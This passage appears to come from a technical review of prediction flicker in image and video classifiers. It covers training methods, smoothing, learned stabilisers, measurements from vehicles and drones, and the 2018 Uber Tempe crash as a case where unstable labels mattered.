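The proof assumes that δ comes from a norm, such as the sum of absolute differences. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy doesn't come from a norm, so 1/2 isn't necessarily a safe limit for these classifiers. Dutson and colleagues also tested their method on other tasks, including image enhancement, where it reduced variation between frames by up to about 35% and still produced better images than the original model.

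### The same answer for an altered photograph

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, applied a penalty of this kind to still photographs. For a photograph *x* and a slightly noisy copy *x*′, the loss is

*L*₀(*x*) + α *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)),

where *L*₀ is the ordinary classification loss on the clean photograph, *D* measures how much the two outputs differ, and α is the weight of the penalty. A constant answer makes the second term zero but the first one large. Zheng and colleagues used the method to make the Inception network steadier under compression, rescaling and cropping.

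Data augmentation is a simpler alternative, in which engineers add the altered copies to the training set with the original labels. The two methods differ most on photographs that the network gets wrong. If the network calls a wolf a dog, the stability penalty makes the error steadier by pulling the answer on the noisy copy towards "dog" as well, whereas augmentation pushes both answers towards "wolf".

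Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with data augmentation on ImageNet. Stability training matched or outperformed data augmentation for some distortions. It also gave more robustness to kinds and strengths of distortion absent from training, and depended less on the choice of settings.

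These results are for altered photographs, and training on them has helped little on video. Shankar and colleagues tested networks trained with one of six corruptions: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, blur, contrast changes or JPEG compression. The table shows their results for this and other methods. All the networks are ResNet-50 except the adversarially trained one, which is a larger ResNeXt-101.

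| Training | Anchor accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Gap in points | Share of correct anchors lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-Vid-Robust** | | | | |
| Photographs only | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 22% |
| Corrupted photographs | 68.8% | 53.2% | 15.6 | 23% |
| Adversarial | 54.3% | 40.8% | 13.5 | 25% |
| Fine-tuned on video | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 | 19% |
| Fine-tuned on worst nearby frames | 36.2% | 29.8% | 6.4 | 18% |
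| **YTBB-Robust** | | | | |
| Photographs only | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 | 23% |
| Corrupted photographs | 62.3% | 45.7% | 16.6 | 27% |
| Adversarial | 53.6% | 43.2% | 10.4 | 19% |

On the YouTube frames, training on corrupted photographs raised anchor accuracy by 5.3 points but pm-10 accuracy by only 1.9, so most of the gain was in clips where the network also misclassified a nearby frame. Chance would not easily explain the 3.4-point increase in the gap between the two accuracies. Someone who needs the most clips without an error might still choose this network, since its pm-10 accuracy was slightly higher on both test sets, although those differences are within the error bars.

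### Six regularisers on twelve designs

A regulariser is an addition to training that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Gu and colleagues tested six techniques, most of them regularisers, on their twelve network designs:

- **Weight decay** keeps the network's constants small.
- **Label smoothing** trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence.
- **Clean logit squeezing** penalises large raw scores.
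- **Clean logit pairing** penalises differences between the raw scores of two unrelated images.
- **Adversarial logit pairing** penalises differences between the raw scores of an image and its adversarial copy.
- **Separate class scores** replace the softmax, so that classes no longer compete for a total of one.

Adversarial logit pairing is closely related to stability training. Clean logit pairing comes close to penalizing a network for giving different answers to different images, because it pulls together the scores of images with different labels, and only the ordinary loss keeps them apart. Even so, all the networks stayed within 1.2% of their original accuracy.

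No technique improved conditional accuracy on neighbouring frames for all twelve designs. Gu and colleagues single out gains of 0.8% for MobileNet with adversarial logit pairing, 1.2% for ResNet-152 with weight decay, 1% for VGG19 with clean logit pairing, and 1.3% for VGG19 with logit squeezing.

These gains are larger than they look, because if a network loses only about 3% of its correct answers on a neighbouring frame, a gain of one percentage point removes a third of those errors. But Gu and colleagues compared six techniques on twelve designs, for 72 comparisons in all, and tried 25 settings for each technique, so a few of the best results are probably partly due to chance. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show which gains are real.

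### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the most harmful version of each photograph,

max { *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) : *d* within the allowed limit },

where *d* is a small change to the pixels and *y* is the correct label. A constant answer doesn't help here, because the loss depends on being right, not just on staying the same.

The adversarially trained network in the table had a smaller gap than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both test sets, but also lower accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust it lost a quarter of its correct anchors, slightly more than the ordinary network. (Shankar and colleagues print its gap as 12.4 points, which doesn't match their accuracies; that figure would still mean a loss of 23%.) On the YouTube frames it lost a smaller share than the ordinary network, 19% against 23%, and its pm-10 accuracy was nearly the same.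 So adversarial training may make correct answers steadier on some footage.

Shankar and colleagues then applied the same idea to real video. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid with the loss

max { *L*(*f*(*b*), *y*ₜ) : *b* in *N*ₖ(*x*ₜ) },

where *N*ₖ(*x*ₜ) contains the frames within *k* of frame *x*ₜ that have the same label. This is almost the pm-k score turned into a training loss, so one would expect pm-10 accuracy to rise, perhaps at some cost to ordinary accuracy.

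Instead, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same videos, anchor accuracy fell by 44.6 points, from 80.8% to 36.2%, and pm-10 accuracy fell by 35.9 points, from 65.7% to 29.8%. The paper's text gives smaller losses, 31.3 and 22.7 points, because it uses the ResNet-50 that was never fine-tuned as the baseline. But it uses the ordinarily fine-tuned model as the baseline when it reports that the gap between the two accuracies shrank from 15.1 to 6.4 points.

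With this loss, the gap shrank because the network had fewer correct answers to lose, and there is little sign that the remaining ones became steadier. The ordinary fine-tuned network was right on about 896 anchors and made a mistake on a nearby frame for about 167 of them, or 19%. The network trained on worst frames was right on about 401 and made a nearby mistake for about 71, or 18%, a difference that could easily be chance. Shankar and colleagues interpret the smaller gap more favorably, as a sign that the loss may be promising.

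Pm-10 accuracy, which the training was meant to improve, fell by more than half, so the training did not trade accuracy for stability. It fell possibly because the loss concentrates on the hardest frames. Nobody reviewed the training frames for similarity, so the worst frame near a clear view of a dog might be one in which the dog is blurred or mostly out of sight. Learning mainly from such frames could ruin a network. Alternatively, the network may have learned the training clips well but failed on new ones. Measuring pm-10 accuracy on the training clips would distinguish these explanations. Starting with ordinary fine-tuning and adding the worst-frame loss gradually would be a fairer test of the idea.

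### Learning from video without labels

Unlabelled video is far more plentiful than labelled video, and it shows how objects look as they move. Self-supervised learning uses it by training a network on a task whose answers come from the data itself. For video, a natural task is to give frames from the same shot similar embeddings.

A constant embedding would do this perfectly, so the usual methods also push unrelated frames apart. The triplet loss for a frame with embedding *e* is

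max { ‖*e* − *e*₊‖² − ‖*e* − *e*₋‖² + *m*, 0 },

where *e*₊ is the embedding of another frame from the same shot, *e*₋ is the embedding of a frame from elsewhere, and *m* is a positive margin. The loss is zero only if the related frame is closer than the unrelated one by at least *m*. If all embeddings are identical, the loss is *m*, so a constant output is no longer a solution.

In *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 in this way on 3.7 million YouTube videos. Their method, VIVI, also trains the network to predict the embedding of one shot from other shots in the same video. In one version, they trained the network on ImageNet's labelled photographs at the same time, and expected its predictions to be stable across neighbouring frames.

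*Representation learning from videos in-the-wild* (Romijnders, Mahendran and colleagues, 2020) added a triplet loss for objects. An existing detector finds and labels the objects in each frame, and the loss pulls together the embeddings of objects with the same label.

*Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations* (Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues, 2022) introduced VITO, which compares frames from anywhere within a 2.56-second clip. It also learns which parts of each frame to compare, since objects may have moved between frames. The researchers then froze the network and trained a final layer on ImageNet's labels.

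The table gives the scores on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. Results from different groups are not strictly comparable.

| Network | Anchor accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Gap in points | Share of correct anchors lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tschannen and colleagues** | | | | |
| ImageNet labels only | 68.0% | 49.9% | 18.1 | 27% |
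| VIVI with ImageNet labels | 62.2% | 46.3% | 15.9 | 26% |
| **Romijnders and colleagues** | | | | |
| VIVI, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 57.9% | 36.5% | 21.4 | 37% |
| Same, with object loss | 61.7% | 43.4% | 18.3 | 30% |
| VIVI with ImageNet labels | 58.7% | 41.7% | 17.0 | 29% |
| Same, with object loss | 59.7% | 44.0% | 15.7 | 26% |
| **Parthasarathy and colleagues** | | | | |
| ImageNet labels only | 67.7% | 52.4% | 15.3 | 23% |
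| Mild adversarial training | 65.2% | 51.6% | 13.6 | 21% |
| DINO | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | 20% |
| VITO | 70.6% | 57.2% | 13.4 | 19% |

Tschannen and colleagues describe VIVI as slightly more robust than the ordinary network, though the difference is within the error bars. VIVI's gap was 2.2 points smaller, but it lost nearly the same share of correct anchors and had fewer clips without a mistake. One would expect this pattern from lower accuracy alone.

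The object loss did better, raising pm-10 accuracy by 6.9 points in the fine-tuned version and 2.3 points in the version trained jointly with ImageNet. With 1,109 anchors, a difference of about four points is enough to rule out chance even without accounting for both networks having seen the same clips, so only the larger gain passes that test. On YTBB-Robust the gains were 2.4 and 2.2 points, again within the error bars, and the gap grew slightly in the fine-tuned version.

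These error bars cover only the choice of test clips, and training adds more variation. When Romijnders and colleagues trained their own VIVI model with ImageNet labels, using slightly fewer videos and different batch sizes, its pm-10 accuracy was 4.6 points lower than Tschannen and colleagues had reported. That difference is twice the gain from adding the object loss to the same kind of network.

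The object loss also brings in extra labels, because the detector had learned 600 categories from labelled photographs. On 19 other image tasks, adding the object loss to VIVI raised average accuracy from 60.9% to 64.1%. When Romijnders and colleagues kept the detector's labels but moved its boxes to random places, accuracy was still 63.4%. Most of the improvement evidently came from information about which objects were in the frame, and the same may be true of the improvement on video.

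VITO is the most encouraging of these methods. It beat the ordinary network by 2.9 points on anchors and 4.8 points at pm-10, and the pm-10 difference is just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance. The differences in the gap and in the share lost could be due to chance. VITO therefore classifies more clips without a mistake, but it's less clear that its correct answers are steadier.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from video. DINO was not trained on video, yet its gap and share lost are about the same as VITO's. Parthasarathy and colleagues searched for clips matching each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then used an ImageNet classifier to discard those in which it didn't recognise the category, leaving 1.18 million of 5 million. VITO's training data was therefore much closer to ImageNet than VIVI's. Training one copy of the network on single frames from these videos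 and another on pairs of frames, then scoring both at pm-10, would isolate the effect of time.

VITO's larger lead at pm-10 shows only that it does better when it has to classify every frame correctly. Parthasarathy and colleagues interpret the lead as robustness that grows with distance from the anchor, which they describe as the cleanest frame. But the anchors are random frames, and pm-10 doesn't test the furthest frames alone.

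VIVI and VITO may also train on frames too far apart in time to reduce flicker. VIVI trained on frames a second apart, and VITO on frames up to 2.56 seconds apart, while the test frames are within about a third of a second of the anchor. Learning that front and side views show the same dog helps a network with recognition, but it doesn't necessarily make the network ignore a one-pixel shift. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that shorter clips of 1.28 seconds gave worse results, but they measured this on image segmentation.

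### Adjusting the network to each image

Test-time training changes the network after deployment. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a network with shared early layers and two branches. One branch classifies the object, and the other predicts the image's rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). The rotation task needs no human labels, so the network can train on any new image. Before classifying the object, it takes a few training steps on rotated copies of that image, which adjust the shared layers.

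In the standard version, the network takes ten steps on each image and then returns to its original state. In the online version, it takes one step per image and keeps the changes. Sun and colleagues tested both with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust:

| Method | Anchor accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.7% |
| Training on both tasks, no change at test time | 63.5% |
| Test-time training, standard | 63.8% |
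| Test-time training, online | 64.3% |

The best result is 1.6 points above ordinary training, or about 18 anchor frames, and half of that gain comes from learning both tasks beforehand. More importantly, all four figures are for anchor frames only, so they show how well the network handles unfamiliar footage but don't measure flicker, even though the test set was built for that.

Test-time training could increase or reduce flicker. The standard version adjusts the network separately for each frame, using random crops, so two nearly identical frames would go through slightly different networks, which adds a new source of variation. The online version carries its adjustments forward, so neighbouring frames would share most of them. But Sun and colleagues shuffled the test images before running it, so their results don't show how it behaves on frames in order.

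Whether the method helps depends on how closely the two tasks are related. Sun and colleagues prove, for simple (convex) models, that a small step on the rotation task also reduces the classification loss if the two tasks' gradients point in sufficiently similar directions. A gradient is the direction of change in the network's constants that raises a loss fastest. The tasks can be poorly related for aeroplanes, because many of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, and the rotation can be predicted from the margins alone. In a separate test with a small CIFAR-10 network, test-time training did not improve accuracy on aeroplanes but raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%.

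### Penalties on consecutive predictions

Two recent methods penalise changes between frames directly. *Time2General* (2026) does this for software that labels every pixel. It compares the class shares at each pixel in frames that are one, two, four or more steps apart and adds up the absolute differences. It includes only pixels where the correct label is the same in both frames, so it doesn't penalise real changes. This avoids the problem of the dog and the cat at any penalty weight, but it requires labels for every pixel in the training frames. A network that always gave the same answer would also avoid the penalty, so training still needs an ordinary loss for accuracy.

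*Learning Time in Static Classifiers* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that needs no video. It turns a photograph into a short sequence by gradually changing its rotation, brightness, position and so on, then trains a single final layer on top of a frozen image encoder. The loss combines ordinary cross-entropy, a term that matches the sequence of outputs to a typical sequence for the class, and a smoothness term that averages the squared change in the class shares from one frame to the next.

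A penalty on squared differences, unlike one on absolute differences, is larger for a sudden jump than for a gradual drift of the same total size. Suppose there are two classes and the share of one rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The absolute differences add up to 1.6 whether this happens in one step or in four equal steps. The squared differences add up to 1.28 in one step but only 0.32 in four.

Neither penalty directly targets label changes. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same, but the absolute penalty is 0.8. If it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the label changes, but the penalty is only 0.04. Training with either penalty should reduce large swings in confidence, but it may leave many of the near-ties that a viewer sees as flicker. A penalty that also widened the margin between the top two classes would address flicker more directly.

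Ding and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy on photographs, from 93.5% to 96.3% on a test of dog breeds and from 94.7% to 96.1% on one of car models. Most of the improvement came simply from training on the artificial sequences, which is a form of augmentation. The method also improved the detection of unusual events in surveillance video, but those results hardly depended on the weight of the smoothness term, so the term was probably not the main cause. None of these results measures stability. Testing two classifiers on human-reviewed video frames, one trained with the smoothness term and one without, would show whether the term reduces flicker.

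## Flicker in systems that run on live video

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then changed its label for her many times. Shankar and colleagues, among others, cite the crash to explain why flicker matters.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published the sequence of labels in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

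| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
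| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

### What each change of label did

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would probably follow the lane, while an object labelled "other" had no goal. The earlier positions showed how the object was moving, but the software discarded them whenever the label changed. Calculating a velocity requires at least two positions, so after most changes the software treated the woman as a new, stationary object, although she was walking towards the car's lane.

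The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake for the next second because Uber had added a delay to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard when doing so could no longer prevent a collision, so after the delay it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the human operator took the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

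A steadier label alone might not have prevented the crash. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the software kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, though it could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. This version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. It also included many other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

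The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against their inattention. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

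The crash is poor evidence about image classifiers, since the recorded labels came from radar and lidar. In the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The software also never labelled her correctly, so in the video tests such a clip would count as an ordinary error on the anchor frame and wouldn't add to the accuracy gap. The case does show that a change of label can do more harm than the wrong label if the rest of the system throws away information each time the label changes.

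### When a system can tolerate flicker

A wrong label that lasts for one frame does no harm if nothing acts on it before the next frame arrives. Many systems also keep a record of each object over time, so they can ignore a brief error, though a badly designed record can make the error last longer.

*Albireo* describes how one missed detection can remove an object from a tracker's output for several frames. A tracker may delete an object as soon as the detector misses it once. When the detector finds the object again, the tracker treats it as new and waits for several detections before reporting it. *Albireo* instead keeps a recently confident detection through at most two consecutive misses. If the detector runs on every frame at 30 frames a second, this bridges gaps of up to about 67 milliseconds. A longer limit would bridge more gaps, but the system would also keep reporting objects for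 longer after they had left.

Flicker is harder to tolerate when a single output can trigger something irreversible, such as hard braking on a busy road. Waiting for more frames before acting reduces this risk, but a car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres a second, or about 0.7 metres during each extra frame. Waiting also doesn't help if the object is visible for only a few frames or if the errors come in long runs.

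### Smoothing and its delay

The simplest way to smooth a classifier's output is an exponential moving average. If *z*ₜ is the score for a class on frame *t*, the smoothed score is

*z̃*ₜ = β*z*ₜ + (1 − β)*z̃*ₜ₋₁,

where β is the weight of the new frame. With β = 1 there is no smoothing, and smaller values give more weight to the past.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, dog and cat, whose scores add up to one, and β is 0.2. A dog is in view for five frames, and the classifier mislabels it on the third. A cat then replaces the dog.

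| Frame | In view | Score for "dog" | Smoothed score | Label before smoothing | Label after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.90 | Dog | Dog |
| 2 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.90 | Dog | Dog |
| 3 | Dog | 0.20 | 0.76 | Cat | Dog |
| 4 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.79 | Dog | Dog |
| 5 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.81 | Dog | Dog |
| 6 | Cat | 0.10 | 0.67 | Cat | Dog |
| 7 | Cat | 0.10 | 0.55 | Cat | Dog |
| 8 | Cat | 0.10 | 0.46 | Cat | Cat |

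Smoothing corrects the error on frame 3 but causes errors on frames 6 and 7. In this short clip, the number of correct frames falls from seven to six, although the label changes only once instead of three times.

The delay grows quickly with stronger smoothing. If the dog's score has been steady at 0.9 for a long time and then drops to 0.1, the smoothed score after *n* frames is 0.1 + 0.8(1 − β)ⁿ. It falls below 0.5 when (1 − β)ⁿ is less than one half. With β = 0.2 this happens on the fourth frame, so the new label is three frames late. With β = 0.05 it is 13 frames late, or 0.43 seconds at 30 frames a second. A car at 45 mph travels nearly 9 metres in that time. A run of errors and the start of a real change affect the average in the same way if their scores are the same, so a filter that keeps the old label through three wrong frames will also keep it through the first three frames of a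 new scene.

Smoothing can also make an error last longer. If the dog's score is steady at 0.55 and drops to 0.05 for a single frame, the smoothed score with β = 0.2 stays below 0.5 for four frames. This can happen when the classifier gives the right answer a middling score and briefly gives a wrong one a high score.

People who process recorded footage can avoid the delay because they can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If they relabel each frame in the table by a majority vote among that frame and the ones just before and after it, the error on frame 3 disappears and the label changes to "cat" on frame 6, when it should. A live system has to use causal smoothing, which relies only on the current and past frames. A causal vote among the latest three frames gives the same labels one frame late, and a live system can't get the offline result any sooner.

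### Learned stabilisers

A fixed average smooths by the same amount whether the scene is still or changing. Dutson and colleagues trained a small network, the controller, to vary the amount. They attach stabilisers to an already trained image model, at its output and at selected layers inside it. Each stabiliser applies the moving average above to the numbers passing through its layer. The controller compares the current frame with the previous one and sets a separate β for each number, so it can smooth a still background heavily and smooth less where something moves.

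In a further version, a stabiliser can also use the previous values at neighbouring positions, so features can move across the image with an object as long as the movement is small enough to stay within the neighbourhood. Training adjusts only the stabilisers and the controller, not the original model's constants. β is about 0.98 at the start of training, so the stabilised model begins almost identical to the original.

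The training loss is the weighted sum of error and frame-to-frame change described under training methods. A perfect model cannot lower its loss by smoothing away real changes if the stability weight λ is below 1/2, but the outputs become the same on every frame if λ is above the number of frames in the clip minus one. Dutson and colleagues trained on clips of eight frames, so the upper limit was 7. When they set λ to 8 for image enhancement and denoising, the outputs became almost constant.

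They tested the method mainly on image enhancement, denoising, depth estimation and segmentation, which labels every pixel. For denoising, they measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, on which a gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. Instability is the average size of the change between consecutive outputs. These results are for video at 240 frames a second with moderate noise:

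| Method | Instability | Quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.2 | 36.6 |
| Fixed average on the output, β = 0.8 | 20.9 | 36.6 |
| Fixed average on the output and inner layers, β = 0.8 | 65.1 | 25.6 |
| Controller with neighbouring positions, λ = 0.4 | 18.9 | 37.2 |

The fixed average on the output gave most of the gain in stability without reducing quality, so the learned method has only a modest advantage here. Averaging inside the network worked very badly because this model estimates the noise and subtracts it. Noise differs from frame to frame, so averaging the estimates weakens them and leaves much of the noise in the picture. A learned stabiliser can avoid smoothing values like these.

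The very high frame rate also helps, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. At 240 frames a second, the method reduced instability by 28% and improved quality. On a second collection, filmed at 24 frames a second and with somewhat stronger noise, the same method and λ reduced instability by about 14% compared with almost no smoothing, and quality fell by 0.6 decibels. Dutson and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to larger movements between frames. Most cameras run much closer to 24 frames a second than to 240, so the second result is a better guide to ordinary video.

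In depth-estimation tests on simulated indoor video corrupted in five ways, the stabilisers reduced instability every time, by between 27% and 65%, but the average depth error rose under three of the corruptions. With heavy JPEG compression, for example, it rose from 5.7% to 6.5% of the true depth. When random frames were blank, so that earlier frames had information the current one lacked, the error fell from 6.5% to 5.0%.

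Segmentation is the closest of the four tasks to classification. On driving footage from a video game, the share of pixels that changed label between consecutive frames fell from 7.9% to 5.9%, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.1%. That is about a quarter fewer label changes, but some of the remaining changes are correct because objects and the camera move, so actual flicker may have fallen by more.

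The paper's only classification test measures accuracy on adversarial images, not flicker. A ResNet-50 classified objects as people or non-people, and stabilisers trained against the same kind of attack raised its accuracy from 77.0% to 88.8%. Whether they would also keep an image classifier's label steady on ordinary video is untested.

### Flicker measured in vehicles and drones

Mishra and colleagues tested traffic-sign recognition on 50,732 frames of driving video. Three existing systems scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower in mean average precision on the video than on still images. Flicker is only one possible reason, since signs in the video are often small, blurred or badly lit.

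Their own system gives better evidence about flicker. It follows each sign over time, stores the classifier's last five labels for it, and outputs the most common one. If that label is frequent enough and its confidence is high enough, the system locks it and changes it only on strong contrary evidence. This raised accuracy by 10.58 points over classifying each frame independently. A vote can correct an error only if the right label is common among the recent ones, so at least a tenth of the classifier's labels were errors that its other labels for the same sign could correct. For the hoverflies mentioned at the start, by contrast, earlier frames could correct only one error in 16.

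The stabilisation took 0.07 milliseconds per processed frame, while classifying each sign took about 20 milliseconds. Mishra and colleagues also ran the whole system in a car for 55 minutes, where it handled about 16 frames a second without overheating. Small on-board computers can therefore run this kind of smoothing.

Jamwal compared several segmentation models on 20 frames sampled from drone footage of one scene. Between consecutive sampled frames, 15.7% of pixels changed label with SegEarth-OV and 25.4% with SegFormer. Both figures include the effect of the drone's movement.

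Jamwal then divided the scenes into cubes 20 centimetres wide and recorded the labels that SegEarth-OV gave each cube over time. On average, 95.7% of the evidence for a cube supported its most common label. But the average cube appeared in only 1.51 frames, so at least 49% of the cubes must have appeared in just one frame and could not show any disagreement between frames. A stability score can therefore be high simply because many cubes were observed only once. Jamwal found much more disagreement among cubes that appeared repeatedly.

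Moving objects also make flicker harder to measure, because some changes in the output are correct. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) studies driving software that predicts what occupies each part of the space around a car. It scores moving and static objects separately to account for these correct changes.

### Do video models flicker less?

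A video model uses several frames for each prediction, which may make it steadier than a model that handles each frame alone. *Time2General* describes two common designs. One estimates how things have moved and shifts its earlier labels to match, so mistakes can build up if the estimates are wrong. The other combines the frames of a short clip directly, which takes more computation. Both can fail if the time between frames differs from that in the training data.

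The usual stability score for segmentation is video consistency. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) defines it as the share of pixels whose predicted label stays the same throughout a window of several frames, among those whose correct label also stays the same. This excludes real changes, but a pixel given the same wrong label in every frame still counts as stable.

*Time2General* reports this score for systems trained on one collection of driving footage and tested on another with added fog. Accuracy here is the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over classes.

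| Training footage | System | Input | Accuracy | Consistency over 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-360 | DepthForge | Single frames | 46.8% | 73.5% |
| | SSP | Video | 25.0% | 43.1% |
| | Time2General | Video | 49.3% | 79.8% |
| ApolloScape | DepthForge | Single frames | 41.8% | 35.6% |
| | SSP | Video | 26.7% | 58.3% |
| | Time2General | Video | 43.3% | 70.9% |

SSP, an existing video model, was less accurate than the single-frame model in both cases. It was less stable after training on KITTI-360 but considerably more stable after training on ApolloScape, so using video evidently doesn't guarantee steadier labels. Time2General was the most accurate and the most stable, but it combines several frames with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, extra information about depth and class names, and a penalty on flicker. DepthForge was also designed for unfamiliar conditions, whereas SSP was not. The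 comparison therefore doesn't show how much the extra frames help. Measuring that would require comparing two versions of the same model, trained on the same footage, one of which receives only the current frame.

Video models can also keep a steady representation while losing the information needed for a correct answer. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) hid parts of video clips from several models that recognise actions. In the most severe version of this test, VideoPrism's embeddings kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 to those of the intact clips, but its accuracy fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1 was right on 46.1% of the same clips.

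Other video models are steady over short periods but drift over longer ones. *FlashDepth* (2025) compared depth models on driving sequences of 200 frames. For each frame, it recorded the factor needed to scale the predicted depths to fit the true ones. This factor varied more and more over the sequence for a model that processed the video in blocks of 32 frames, with no memory of earlier blocks. It varied less for models that carried a memory from frame to frame, and the steadiest model was too slow for live use. A score that compares only neighbouring frames could miss such drift, because each step may be small even when the total error is large.
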